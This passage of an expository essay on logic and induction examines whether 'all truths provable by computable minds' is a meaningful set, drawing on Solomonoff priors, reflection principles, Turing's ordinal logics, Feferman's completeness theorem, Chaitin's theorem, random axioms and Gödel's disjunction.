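The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies trained predictors that come close to the Solomonoff mixture, finds that changing the machine preserves the form of its guarantees but not the constants. The weight of a hypothesis can change by a factor of up to 4^c, with a factor of 2^c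 from the change in description length and another 2^c from rescaling the weights. If c is only 100 bits, the weight can change by a factor of up to about 10^60.

Another reply is to use only conclusions that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) says this is normal practice in algorithmic information theory and treats its own theory's predictions the same way. This approach gives results about the long run, but no definite probability for the bit that follows ten zeros.

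A more ambitious approach is to average over every universal machine instead of choosing one. Young considered such averages to model learning from a set of sequences rather than just one, and proved that the class of averages is exactly the class of Solomonoff priors. Averaging therefore only yields another member of the class, and the choice of weights is as arbitrary as the choice of machine.

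Sterkenburg describes a conflict between two defenses of the Solomonoff prior, a dilemma he credits to a 2023 article by the philosopher Sven Neth. The first defense is that the choice of machine does not matter in the end, because any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so their predictions converge with probability 1 on data from a computable source. The second defense answers the objection that nobody can compute the prior by saying that one can use a computable approximation. But by Putnam's argument, each computable approximation fails on some computable sequence, and different approximations fail on different ones. These approximations need not dominate each other, so using them gives up the guarantee of convergence.

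Sterkenburg goes further, arguing that anyone who makes a prediction has to stop refining the approximation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which Putnam's construction defeats. Otherwise, no computer can carry out the method. He adds that the advice to approximate the Solomonoff prior doesn't rule out any computable prediction method, because one can always choose a universal machine and a limit on running time so that the method counts as an approximation. Anyone who prefers one approximation to another therefore needs other reasons, which in his view amount to substantive assumptions about the data.

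Part of this carries over to Demski's prior. For a fixed grammar, every correct approximation of P_L converges to the same probability for a given sentence. The grammar takes the place of the universal machine, and changing it can change that probability. In the small example, swapping the generator's probabilities for A and not-A reduces the final probability of A from 9/14 to 9/28. With sequences, one can hope that more data will make such differences unimportant. But when the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, two reasoners with different grammars can disagree about it however long they compute, because each approaches the value its own grammar determines.

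## Why the truths provable by some computable system are all the truths

To make Dai's proposal exact, we can fix a language, such as the language of arithmetic, and consider every sound computable deduction system in it. Let U be the set of sentences that at least one of these systems proves. This is the natural formal reading of "all truths that can be proved by computable minds". But U is the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, including any that nobody will ever have reason to believe.

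### The collapse

The proof has two steps:

1. Every sentence in U is true, because it is a theorem of a sound system.
2. Every true sentence A is in U. Take the system whose only axiom is A, with the ordinary rules of logic. A program can list its theorems, and they are all true, because the rules lead only from truths to truths. So the system is sound and computable, and it proves A in one line.

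Suppose one system has the twin prime conjecture as its only axiom and another has its negation. Both are easy to program. If the conjecture is either true or false, exactly one of the two systems is sound, and U contains its axiom. We can't tell from this argument which system is sound. Requiring every system to include PA would not help, since PA with A added is also sound whenever A is true.

Dai wrote that we know there are truths outside L. Gödel's theorem may seem to support this, but compare two statements:

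- For every sound computable system, there is a truth that the system does not prove.
- There is a truth that no sound computable system proves.

Gödel showed that no single consistent, computable system proves every truth. It does not follow that some truth is unprovable in all of them, and the two-step proof shows that each truth is provable in at least one. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

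Any finite number of sound systems can be merged into one, because their axioms are all true, but no program can merge all of them. A program that did so would have to find enough sound systems to cover every truth, without including any unsound ones, and run them in parallel. It would then list exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out. A program could run all deduction systems in parallel, sound or not, but it would print both the twin prime conjecture and its negation.

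### No widest sound system

Dai was looking for a counterpart to the Solomonoff prior that a computable reasoner could not usefully extend. A single deduction system cannot meet this requirement. Let F be any sound computable system that includes PA, and let Con(F) be the arithmetical sentence stating that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in F. Con(F) is true because F is sound, but F does not prove it, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Adding Con(F) to F as an axiom gives a system that is still sound and computable but proves more than F.

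The argument also applies to much stronger systems. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) describes a series of systems that begins with PA. Second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, proves Con(PA) but not its own consistency. Third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of those sets, proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic but not its own. The pattern continues through the systems of set theory, and Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied related series that continue past every finite stage. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls systems like PA "essentially incomplete" because every consistent computable extension of them is also incomplete.

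U is wide enough, since it contains the theorems of every sound system. But no program lists U, so a system that a computer can run is never the widest. A program can approximate the Solomonoff prior in the limit, but it can't approximate U this way. Suppose a program labeled each sentence true or false and kept revising the labels, and each label eventually settled on the right answer. One could then turn a description of the program into an arithmetical definition of truth, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem.

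### Consistency in place of soundness

Consistency is a natural alternative to soundness because it does not presuppose a notion of truth. The systems must then have some minimum content, because pure logic allows a world with only one object and so does not refute even "0 = 1". A system with that sentence as its only axiom is consistent. Let C be the set of sentences provable in at least one consistent computable system that includes PA.

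A sentence A belongs to C exactly when PA does not refute it. If PA refutes A, then any system that includes PA and proves A is inconsistent. If PA does not refute A, then PA with A added is consistent and proves A. So whenever PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, C contains both the sentence and its negation.

Con(PA) is such a sentence. Adding its negation to PA gives the consistent but unsound system described in the first section, and adding Con(PA) itself gives a sound one, so C contains both. In *PA is consistent*, a mailing list post, Solovay (2004) pointed out that the unsound system may not convince someone who doubts the consistency of PA. He suggested replacing PA with Robinson arithmetic, a weaker theory without induction, to show that a consistent system can prove a falsehood.

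Koellner notes that PA's consistency guarantees only that PA cannot prove Con(PA). To conclude that PA cannot refute Con(PA) either, one must also assume that PA proves no false Σ1 sentences, which is a limited form of soundness.

If a system F is consistent but not sound, adding Con(F) can make it inconsistent. *The consistency of inconsistency claims* (Oxford University Press, 2016) gives a short proof. Let T be PA plus the negation of Con(PA). T is consistent, so Con(T) is true. But T proves that PA is inconsistent, and since T includes all of PA, it also proves that T is inconsistent. Adding the true sentence Con(T) therefore makes T inconsistent, while adding its false negation does not. The paper concludes that when we trust a theory's consistency but not its truth, adding the claim that it is inconsistent may sometimes be safer. This is safer only in that it avoids contradiction, because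 the added claim is false if the theory is consistent.

For Π1 sentences, however, consistency is enough. PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, so C contains none of them, and the Π1 sentences in C are exactly the true ones. Restricting C to Π1 sentences gives a version of Dai's L that can be defined without a general notion of truth. This version still contains every true Π1 sentence, so the triviality problem remains. C also includes false sentences that are not Π1, such as the negation of Con(PA), which is Σ1.

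Keeping those out requires the notion of soundness, and therefore of truth. This also answers Dai's question about whether L can be defined formally. No formula of arithmetic defines U, because by Tarski's theorem none defines arithmetical truth. In a richer language, such as that of set theory, one can define truth for simple equations and then work upwards: "not A" is true if A is not, "for all n, A(n)" is true if every instance is, and so on. One can then define soundness, and from it U. But U is the same set as the truths already defined, so defining it through provability adds nothing. The result also depends on the language chosen.

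### Printing a truth and knowing it

Dai wrote of truths provable by "computable minds", whereas Demski's reply concerned truths provable by "computable logics". A defender of Dai could object to the substitution because a mind that proves a theorem has reasons to believe it. A program can print the twin prime conjecture and nothing else without any grounds for it, and an equally simple program can print the negation.

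Van Atten and Kennedy make a similar distinction in *Gödel’s Modernism* when they ask which sentences an extension of ZFC can settle. They allow only new axioms that we can see to be true, since the question would otherwise be trivial. They cite Gödel's remark that a proof, in the relevant sense, is "a sequence of thoughts convincing a sound mind", not just a sequence of expressions that meets formal conditions.

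One could restrict L to truths that some computable mind could prove from axioms it has grounds to accept. This blocks the second step of the collapse, because the truth of A alone doesn't give anyone grounds to accept A. But the defender then has to explain what counts as grounds. If an axiom's truth were enough, L would again contain every truth, and if grounds meant a proof in some particular system, L would contain only what that system can prove.

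The defender also cannot demand a proof of every axiom. In *Absolute Provability and Safe Knowledge of Axioms*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson observes that our present mathematical knowledge is presumably finite. Tracing it back therefore eventually leads to first principles that we came to know in some way other than by proof.

Williamson uses this to argue that every mathematical truth is provable in principle. For any true sentence A that present methods cannot prove, there could be a species whose members find A obvious and treat it as an axiom, as we treat our own axioms. If this conviction is a stable part of their nature, they could not easily have been wrong about A, and Williamson would say that they know it. They can then prove A in one line. In a review of the volume containing the paper, Raatikainen describes the argument as a slippery slope with no principled place to stop.

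*Interview with Timothy Williamson* (2021) uses the continuum hypothesis as an example. If the hypothesis is either true or false, then either it or its negation is a truth that current methods cannot prove. Williamson thinks some possible species could know that truth, and nothing in the example requires the species to be uncomputable. So even if L contains only what some possible computable mind could know, it still contains every truth.

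One could object that the members of this species are no better off than the printing program, because they were lucky to be built so that a truth seems obvious to them and can give no reason for it. But it is also hard to justify mathematical induction without already relying on something like it. Anyone who rejects the species' axiom needs a test that our axioms pass and theirs fails, and Dai's proposal does not include one.

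### Which minds and how much certainty

A defender might restrict L to what human beings can prove. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, argues that this is not a well-defined set either, partly because mathematicians differ. Some, unlike Avron, believe they can see that measurable cardinals, an enormous kind of infinity, exist. Anyone who knows that they exist also knows that ZFC plus an axiom asserting their existence is consistent. This consistency claim is a Π1 sentence of arithmetic, and a doubter has no obvious way to know it.

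So it matters whether L belongs to one mind or to all of them together. If each mind has its own program that reproduces its theorems, a single program can list everything a finite group of people can prove by running their programs in turn. But this does not guarantee a single program for all possible minds, just as having a system for each truth does not give one system for all truths.

Certainty also comes in degrees. Avron ranks kinds of mathematics largely by how freely their proofs use infinity. The strictest kind excludes infinite objects. Predicative mathematics is next, allowing collections that can always be extended but are never complete, and ZFC and its extensions follow. Avron would call only predicative mathematics absolutely certain, whereas many set theorists see no reason to stop at ZFC. Each threshold for certainty gives a different L. For Π1 sentences, the choice of threshold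 depends on which theories we trust to be consistent. If a theory T proves a Π1 sentence, so does PA with Con(T) added, so the proof in T makes us no more certain of the sentence than we are that T is consistent.

Gödel considered the set of everything an idealised human mind could prove, which lies between the theorems of one system and all truths. Koellner calls this set K. In 1951 Gödel argued that either no program can list K or some truths lie outside K, because a program that listed exactly the truths would contradict the incompleteness theorem. Dai's claim that some truths lie outside L corresponds to the second possibility. Gödel's argument would establish Dai's claim only if we already knew that a program could list L, and the computability of each individual mind does not guarantee that.

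Gödel called his conclusion a mathematically established fact. Avron objects that this assumes K is a definite set, and that the same reasoning would apply to the truths provable in "some sound formal system". Those truths make up U, and we know which possibility holds for U, because it contains every truth and no program lists it. Avron also mentions the truths provable in some "sound and justified" formal system, which is close to what Dai's defender wants, but "justified" raises the same problem as "grounds". Koellner finds little agreement even on the basic principles for K, because people disagree about how idealised the mind is supposed to be.

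Contrary to Williamson, Wrigley (2019) argues in *Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory* that some arithmetical truths have no proof that human beings could recognise. If so, a version of L restricted to human minds is smaller than the set of truths. But Wrigley adds that nobody can give an example that we would recognise as such a truth, because we would first have to know that it is true.

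One can simply choose a stopping point. *Platonistic Formalism* (Horsten, 2001) examines the proposal that the mathematical truths are, with some qualifications, just the theorems of ZFC, and argues that it is harder to dismiss than one might think. L would then be a definite set that a program can list, but the proposal gives an odd account of general statements. If ZFC is consistent, it proves of each number separately that it does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, but it does not prove that this holds for all numbers. The general statement would then not be true, even though every instance of it would be.

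### More axioms without an end

Demski's practical remark about adding true axioms does not depend on any definition of L. Adding a true sentence that a sound system does not prove makes the system stronger, and there is always another such sentence to add. But a false axiom may look just as good. If PA proves neither the twin prime conjecture nor its negation, one can add either to PA without ever reaching a contradiction, even though one of the resulting systems is unsound.

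The analogy with the Solomonoff prior fails here because a union has no weights. A mixture can include bad predictors because its weights limit their influence, but a single false axiom puts a falsehood in the union. The closer analogue is a weighted mixture of axiom sets, such as the priors in the previous section. Demski's 2012 prior gives both Con(PA) and its negation some probability, so nobody has to know in advance which axioms are true.

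A reasoner that has to decide which axioms to accept still has no natural point at which to stop adding them. If it has good reason to believe that F is sound, it has equally good reason to accept Con(F). Adding Con(F) to F gives a new system, which is sound if F is, and the same argument applies to it. Extending the system this way gives the reasoner no information about the twin prime conjecture unless one of the extended systems proves or refutes it.

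## Limiting which axioms a system may add

Dai's set of provable truths contains every truth because any true sentence can serve as an axiom. One could try to save the proposal by restricting the choice of axioms. A good restriction would prevent a system from proving the twin prime conjecture in one line by taking it as an axiom, but allow the axioms that mathematicians have reason to add.

### Reflection principles

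The most cautious restriction starts from PA and allows only reflection principles, which are axioms stating that an already accepted system is consistent or sound. Anyone who trusts a system has reason to trust these axioms about it too. The twin prime conjecture is not a reflection principle, so it could not be added as an axiom. This restriction has three main versions.

| Principle | What it adds to a system T |
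|---|---|
| Consistency | T does not prove a contradiction. |
| Local reflection | For each sentence A: if T proves A, then A. |
| Uniform reflection | For each formula A(x): for every n, if T proves A(n), then A(n). |

T cannot prove local reflection, even though it looks too obvious to need adding. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains Martin Löb's 1955 theorem that T proves "if T proves A, then A" only when T already proves A. So if PA does not prove the twin prime conjecture, it also does not prove "if PA proves the twin prime conjecture, then the conjecture is true."

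The sequence starts with PA as T₀, and each system Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus a reflection principle for Tₙ. The system T_ω comes after all the finite stages and has the axioms of every Tₙ. Here ω is the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity, through ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on to ω·2, ω², ω^ω and beyond. The system at ω + 1 is T_ω plus a reflection principle for T_ω.

A complication arises at this point. A sentence of arithmetic can refer to the infinitely many axioms of T_ω only through a program that lists them. Many programs list the same axioms, PA cannot always prove that they do, and the consistency statements built from two such programs can differ in strength. So each stage needs a name that includes a program. Such a name is called an ordinal notation. The standard notations are those of Stephen Kleene's system O, which *Truth and Turing* sets out in modern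 terms:

- 0 is the notation for the ordinal 0.
- If a is a notation for an ordinal, suc(a) is a notation for the next one.
- If a program e, given the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, outputs an increasing sequence of notations, lim(e) is a notation for the limit of their ordinals.

Each finite ordinal has exactly one notation, but ω has infinitely many, because infinitely many programs output increasing sequences of finite notations. No program can decide which expressions are notations, and no formula of arithmetic defines the set of notations.

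### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition, which is making judgements without conscious reasoning, and ingenuity, which is arranging propositions so that the remaining intuitive steps are hard to doubt. He accepted that Gödel's theorem rules out eliminating intuition, but he hoped to confine it to recognising that an expression is a notation for an ordinal, and to make every other step mechanical. He called a logic of this kind an ordinal logic. *Ordinal logics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) defines it as a uniform computable way of associating a formal system with each computable representation of an ordinal.

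Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a notation for ω + 1 whose system proves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* gives a modern version of the argument, in which each step adds only a consistency statement. Applied to Goldbach's conjecture, the argument uses a program e that, on input n, checks whether each of the first n even numbers above 2 is the sum of two primes. If they all are, e outputs the notation for n. Otherwise, it outputs suc(lim(e)), which is supposed to come just after the limit that e itself defines. A program can refer to its own code by a construction similar to the diagonal lemma.

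If the conjecture is true, e outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever. Then lim(e) is a notation for ω, and suc(lim(e)) is a notation for ω + 1.

If the conjecture is false, e eventually outputs suc(lim(e)). The system at lim(e) then contains the system at suc(lim(e)), one of whose axioms is that the system at lim(e) is consistent. So the system at lim(e) proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

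PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if Goldbach's conjecture is false, the system at lim(e) is inconsistent. The system at suc(lim(e)) has the consistency of the system at lim(e) as an axiom, so it proves the conjecture.

This proof doesn't use the infinitely many consistency statements below ω. The encyclopedia supplement shows that an odd description of PA would serve the same purpose. The description gives a system the axioms of PA and, if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample, also the axiom 0 = 1. If the conjecture is true, this system is just PA, but the consistency statement based on this description implies the conjecture. Turing's series has to go past ω only because ω is the first stage with more than one notation.

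The collapse therefore returns for Π1 sentences. One may no longer add Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom, but one may choose a notation that is genuine only if the conjecture is true. Turing recognized this and wrote that his completeness theorem "as usual is of no value". The completeness theorem showed that his ordinal logic could prove Fermat's last theorem, which was then open, if Fermat's last theorem was true. But anyone who accepted the required notation would already be assuming Fermat's last theorem.

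Turing had also hoped to measure the depth of a theorem by the smallest ordinal needed to prove it. This measure makes sense only if any two notations for the same ordinal prove the same theorems. He showed that, for almost any reasonable system of notations, an ordinal logic with this property cannot also be complete.

### From Π1 sentences to all of arithmetic

Turing wanted a similar result for Π2 sentences, such as the twin prime conjecture. The encyclopedia supplement shows that local reflection cannot provide one, because everything it proves, at any notation, follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences. Suppose everything a system T proves follows from these. Then so does each new axiom "if T proves A, then A". If T proves A, then A follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences, and A implies the axiom. If T does not prove A, then "T does not prove A" is a true Π1 sentence, and it implies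 the axiom. But PA and the true Π1 sentences do not imply every true Π2 sentence. If they did, a Σ2 formula could define the set of true Π2 sentences, which is impossible.

Uniform reflection is stronger because it leads from separate cases to a general statement. Suppose we can prove that T proves each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. Uniform reflection for T then gives "for all n, A(n)", which T itself may not prove. Feferman showed in 1962 that repeating this principle is enough to prove every true sentence of arithmetic, however many alternating quantifiers it has. His proof used only notations for ordinals below ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

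Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a shorter proof in three steps:

1. For any arithmetical sentence A, they construct a computable ordering L of a set of numbers. PA proves that L puts its elements in a line. L is a well-order, meaning that no sequence in it descends forever, exactly when A is true.
2. If A is true, PA proves it with the help of induction along L. This is the principle that every element of L has a property if each element has it whenever all earlier elements do.
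3. Uniform reflection, repeated along L and then once more at the top, proves this induction principle.

For the twin prime conjecture, one can choose L so that it looks like the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on if the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, the first copy of the numbers is followed by infinitely many more, arranged as densely as the fractions, so one can move down from copy to copy forever. Someone who does not know whether the conjecture is true cannot tell which of the two orderings the program for L produces.

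This construction also gives sharper bounds. Reflection along a computable ordering of type ωⁿ + 1 is enough for any true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence, so if the twin prime conjecture is true, it needs at most ω + 1 steps. For every n ≥ 1, some true Π₂ₙ sentence requires an ordering longer than ωⁿ. For Kleene's notations, which satisfy stricter conditions than orderings in general, the corresponding bound is ωⁿ⁺¹ + 1. Ordinals below ω^ω are then enough for all of arithmetic, and Pakhomov and colleagues show that no smaller bound suffices.

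They call Feferman's theorem a negative result because, with arbitrary notations, the number of steps does not measure the strength of a sentence. The number of steps does reflect a system's strength when the notations are natural, but "natural" has no agreed definition.

One might instead fix a single path through O, in which each notation comes before or after every other. Feferman proved that adding axioms along some paths yields every arithmetical truth. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), no such path can be defined even by a formula of the form "there is a set of numbers such that…" followed by an arithmetical condition, although such formulas can express more than arithmetic can.

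The philosopher Stewart Shapiro suggested that the key to using these results is being able to decide which expressions are notations. But the set O of notations already encodes all arithmetical truth, so someone who could do this would not need Feferman's theorem, as the mailing list post *Progressions of theories* points out. We can't do this in general, but a system reached by reflection represents part of our knowledge if we know that its notation is genuine.

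### Requiring a proof that the notation is good

A natural response is to require a proof that a notation is genuine before using it. Georg Kreisel proposed this, and Feferman developed it into autonomous progressions, in which one may move to the system at a notation only if an earlier system in the progression proves that the notation stands for an ordinal, usually by proving that its ordering is a well-order.

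This blocks Turing's trick. To show that lim(e) is a notation, an earlier system would have to prove that e always outputs finite notations. That would prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so the notation becomes available only after the conjecture has been proved.

PA can certify some notations by itself, because it proves induction for every ordinal below ε₀, the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that induction up to ε₀ proves the consistency of PA, so PA cannot prove that principle. Other systems in the progression can certify notations that PA cannot, and the process continues.

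In the 1960s, Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently used autonomous systems to find the limit of predicative mathematics, the restricted part of mathematics that Avron considers absolutely certain. The limit is an ordinal called Γ₀, although some logicians have since argued that predicative reasoning extends beyond it. On the usual account, predicative methods do not prove Kruskal's theorem, an accepted result about infinite sequences of finite trees.

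This restriction avoids the collapse but still falls short of what Dai wanted. A program can list the theorems of an entire autonomous progression by starting with the base system and adding the corresponding system whenever a proof certifies a notation. The whole progression is therefore a single computable deduction system, and if it is sound, it cannot prove some truths, including its own consistency. Someone convinced that every step is legitimate has good reason to believe that the whole progression is consistent, but the rules do not allow adding that belief as an axiom.

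### Charging for axioms by length

A prior can discourage extra axioms without forbidding them by giving less weight to systems with longer programs. Each deduction system gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of a program that lists its theorems. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. This is similar to Demski's priors, except that a false system keeps its weight unless someone removes it.

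Any truth can still be an axiom, because a system with that truth as its only axiom has a program of finite length. But at most about a million programs can have a weight of one in a million or more, so nearly all of the infinitely many systems with a single true axiom have a very small weight.

A short program can prove long sentences, and the program for PA proves infinitely many of them. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem shows that other truths can be proved only by longer programs. The theorem concerns the Kolmogorov complexity C(x) of a bit string x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. At most a fraction 2^−c of the strings of n bits have complexity below n − c. Yet Gregory Chaitin showed in 1971 that PA cannot prove "C(x) > n" for any string x once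 n exceeds some fixed number.

*The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) explains the argument as a version of Berry's paradox, with which Dai began the 2009 exchange. Suppose PA proved "C(x) > 1,000,000" for some x. A program could search through PA's proofs, stop at the first one that ends in a statement of this form, and print the string it mentions. If the search routine takes 10,000 bits, the whole program takes about 10,020, because writing the number 1,000,000 takes only another 20. This program would print a string that, by a theorem of PA, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. Since PA is sound, it has no such theorem. But all strings of 1,000,100 bits, except a fraction smaller than 2^−98, have a complexity above a million.

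The same reasoning shows that a sound system needs a long program to prove these truths. Suppose a sound system with a program of m bits proves "C(x) > 1,000,000" for some x, and searching its theorems takes another 10,000 bits of code. The search program then has m + 10,000 bits and prints x, so m must be greater than 990,000. Every sound system that proves such a statement therefore has a weight below 2^−990,000.

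Bienvenu and colleagues mention another proof, which suggests that complexity is not really essential to the limit on what PA can prove about C(x). This is a reason not to conclude from the limit that a system cannot prove more than the information its axioms contain. One can construct a program p such that, for any program q, PA cannot refute the claim that p and q behave the same way. PA therefore cannot rule out that p prints x, for any string x, so it cannot prove that C(x) is greater than the length of p.

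Penalizing added axioms by their length does not repair Dai's definition, because the set still contains every truth. It also does not help distinguish truths from falsehoods. For example, the negation of the twin prime conjecture is only slightly longer than the conjecture, so the two receive almost the same penalty. Penalizing Turing's notations instead of axioms would not change much. One fixed program turns any Π1 sentence into the corresponding notation, so the notation's penalty exceeds the sentence's by at most a fixed number of bits.

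### Drawing axioms at random

One can toss a coin n times, record the result as a string x, and add the axiom "C(x) ≥ n − 1000" to PA. The axiom is false with probability below about 2^−1000, and PA cannot prove it if n is large enough. In *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, Shen (2011) asked whether such axioms could be used to prove anything interesting while remaining practically certain that it is true. He answered no, and Bienvenu and colleagues developed the result further.

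One scheme lets a system add randomly chosen axioms. If the current system proves that at most a fraction δ of the members of some finite set lack a property R, one may draw a member r at random, add "r has R" as an axiom, and subtract δ from an allowance that starts at ε. Later steps may depend on earlier results, and the process must end before the allowance runs out.

The probability that a false statement ever enters the system is at most ε. To see why, work backwards from the end of the process. Suppose the remaining budget is δ and the next step costs τ. The new axiom is false with a probability of at most τ. If it is true, the rest of the process introduces a falsehood with a probability of at most δ − τ. The total risk is therefore at most

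τ + (1 − τ)(δ − τ) = δ − τ(δ − τ) ≤ δ.

A million draws with a risk of 2^−1000 each thus carry a total risk below 2^−980.

Disappointingly, if a random process proves a particular sentence with probability greater than ε, then PA proves that sentence without any random axioms. Shen gives an argument for a single draw. Suppose PA proves that at most 10 of 1,024 strings lack R, so that the budget is 10/1,024. Suppose also that for 11 of the strings, adding the axiom "x has R" would be enough to prove a sentence F. PA proves that at least one of these 11 has R, since at most 10 strings lack it, and F follows whichever one it is, so PA proves F. Therefore, if PA does not prove F, at most 10 of the 1,024 possible draws can lead to it. Bienvenu and colleagues extend this to any number of draws by working backwards as before.

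This does not contradict Chaitin's theorem. The coin will almost certainly produce some truth that PA cannot prove, but nobody can choose in advance which one. If PA does not prove the twin prime conjecture, a process with a budget of 2^−980 has at most a 2^−980 chance of proving it.

Random axioms may be more useful for shortening proofs. In the example, the ordinary proof of F has 11 cases, but with longer strings the number of cases can grow exponentially. Suppose we want to prove that two expressions define the same polynomial over a large finite field. Different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so for most elements r, agreement at r implies agreement everywhere. We can draw r at random, add this implication as an axiom, and then check that the expressions agree at r.

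Bienvenu and colleagues use steps like this to show that the saving is probably real. If every random proof could be turned into an ordinary one with only a polynomial increase in length, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, which few complexity theorists expect. Every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory would then have short, easily checked proofs for its positive answers.

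If one adds every true statement of the form "C(x) > n" instead of a random selection, however, PA proves every true Π1 sentence. In Shen's argument, a computer runs all programs in parallel and records the shortest one found so far for each string. After some number tₙ of steps, it has found the shortest program for every string of up to n bits. Any program a little shorter than n bits either stops within tₙ steps or never stops. If it stopped later, it would give a short description of a number larger than tₙ. From that number one could compute the complexity of every n-bit string and pick out a string with no short description, which is a contradiction.

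With the complexity axioms, PA can prove the value of tₙ. It can therefore prove that any short program still running after tₙ steps will never stop. Every Π1 sentence is equivalent to the statement that a certain program never stops, so PA can then prove every true Π1 sentence. Axioms for one well-chosen string of each length would be enough, according to Bienvenu and colleagues, whereas one can add axioms for most strings of each length and still have a weak system.

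So the collapse returns, but only for Π1 sentences. Together, the true axioms of this kind prove exactly what follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences. Local reflection over all notations has the same limit. In both cases, no program can select the axioms that reach this limit.

### Accepting axioms for their consequences

Gödel favoured a less mechanical way of choosing axioms. From the 1940s he argued that mathematicians should look for new axioms of set theory, especially ones asserting that very large infinite sets exist. He thought that an axiom could deserve acceptance even if it was not self-evident, as long as it had enough good consequences, such as simpler proofs of known theorems or new results that mathematicians could check in other ways. Pavlovic and Pavlovic, in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, compare his later view to the practice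 of science, where researchers add assumptions step by step and treat completeness as a distant goal.

The best example concerns the projective sets, which are the sets of real numbers that one can build from simple ones by repeatedly taking complements and continuous images. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every projective set is Lebesgue measurable, which roughly means that it has a well-defined length. ZFC does not settle the question. In the 1980s, Hugh Woodin, Donald Martin and John Steel showed that every projective set is measurable if there are enough Woodin cardinals, an extremely large kind of infinity. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that many set theorists find such axioms plausible, although they are more controversial than those of ZFC. These large-cardinal axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis.

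Gödel's standard excludes an axiom whose only merit is that it proves the twin prime conjecture. But a false axiom can also have useful consequences. For example, adding to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a system that is consistent but unsound. This system never gives a wrong result for a finite calculation. It also has much shorter proofs of some theorems of PA, which follows from a general theorem about added axioms that Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published in 1971. Mathematicians reject the axiom because they believe that PA is sound, and they could not learn that by counting correct calculations and shorter proofs.

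The standard therefore depends on judgement. It is unclear how far judgement can guide the choice of axioms, or whether a program could list all the axioms that mathematicians would ever accept.

### Gödel's disjunction

That question bears on Gödel's 1951 argument about K, the set of everything that an idealised human mind could prove. He concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the power of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". A Diophantine problem is a question about the whole-number solutions of an equation such as x² + y² = 3, which has none. Results that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 make the second alternative concrete. For every sound computable system with enough arithmetic, some equation has no whole-number solutions, but the system cannot prove this. If human mathematics is the output of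 one such system, then some equation has no whole-number solutions, but no human could ever prove this.

Gödel thought the second alternative would count against the view that mathematics is our own creation. But he believed the first, because he thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. This was a philosophical argument, and he acknowledged that the incompleteness theorems do not decide between the two alternatives.

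The philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed in 1961 that no machine can match the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued similarly. They said that for any machine that does arithmetic consistently, we can see the truth of a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot prove. The standard reply, which goes back to Putnam, is that we can see that the sentence is true only if we know that the machine is consistent. There is no reason to think that we can always know this, just as we cannot always recognise which of Turing's notations are genuine.

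Paul Benacerraf concluded more cautiously in 1967 that, as far as the theorems show, he might be a Turing machine but could not find out which one. If this is true of human mathematicians collectively, a program can list the human version of Dai's L, but nobody could both identify that program and know that all its theorems are true. Anyone who did would also know that the program is consistent, which the program itself cannot prove.

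## What a computable reasoner can believe about unprovable statements

If we replace proof with rational belief in Dai's proposal, a reasoner can form an opinion about Goldbach's conjecture without waiting for a proof. Mathematicians who believe the conjecture do so partly because every even number above 2 that anyone has checked is the sum of two primes. This raises the question of how accurate a program's probabilities can be for statements that its axioms neither prove nor disprove.

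### Checking cases

In January 2013, Demski suggested a simple rule for assigning probabilities to Π1 sentences. After checking N cases and finding them all true, the reasoner gives the general statement a probability of 1 − 1/N. If it finds a counterexample, it lowers the probability to 0 permanently. For Goldbach's conjecture, the probability approaches 1 if the conjecture is true and eventually drops to 0 if it is false, because the search will reach a counterexample. This holds even if PA cannot prove the conjecture.

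Demski called the rule very rough, and it can give a false statement a high probability for a long time. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any number above 1, at least half of the numbers up to it have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This first fails at 906,150,257. Just before that point, the rule would have put the chance of a counterexample at about one in 900 million. Demski thought this chance should shrink more slowly, roughly like the chance that a program that has run for N steps will eventually stop.

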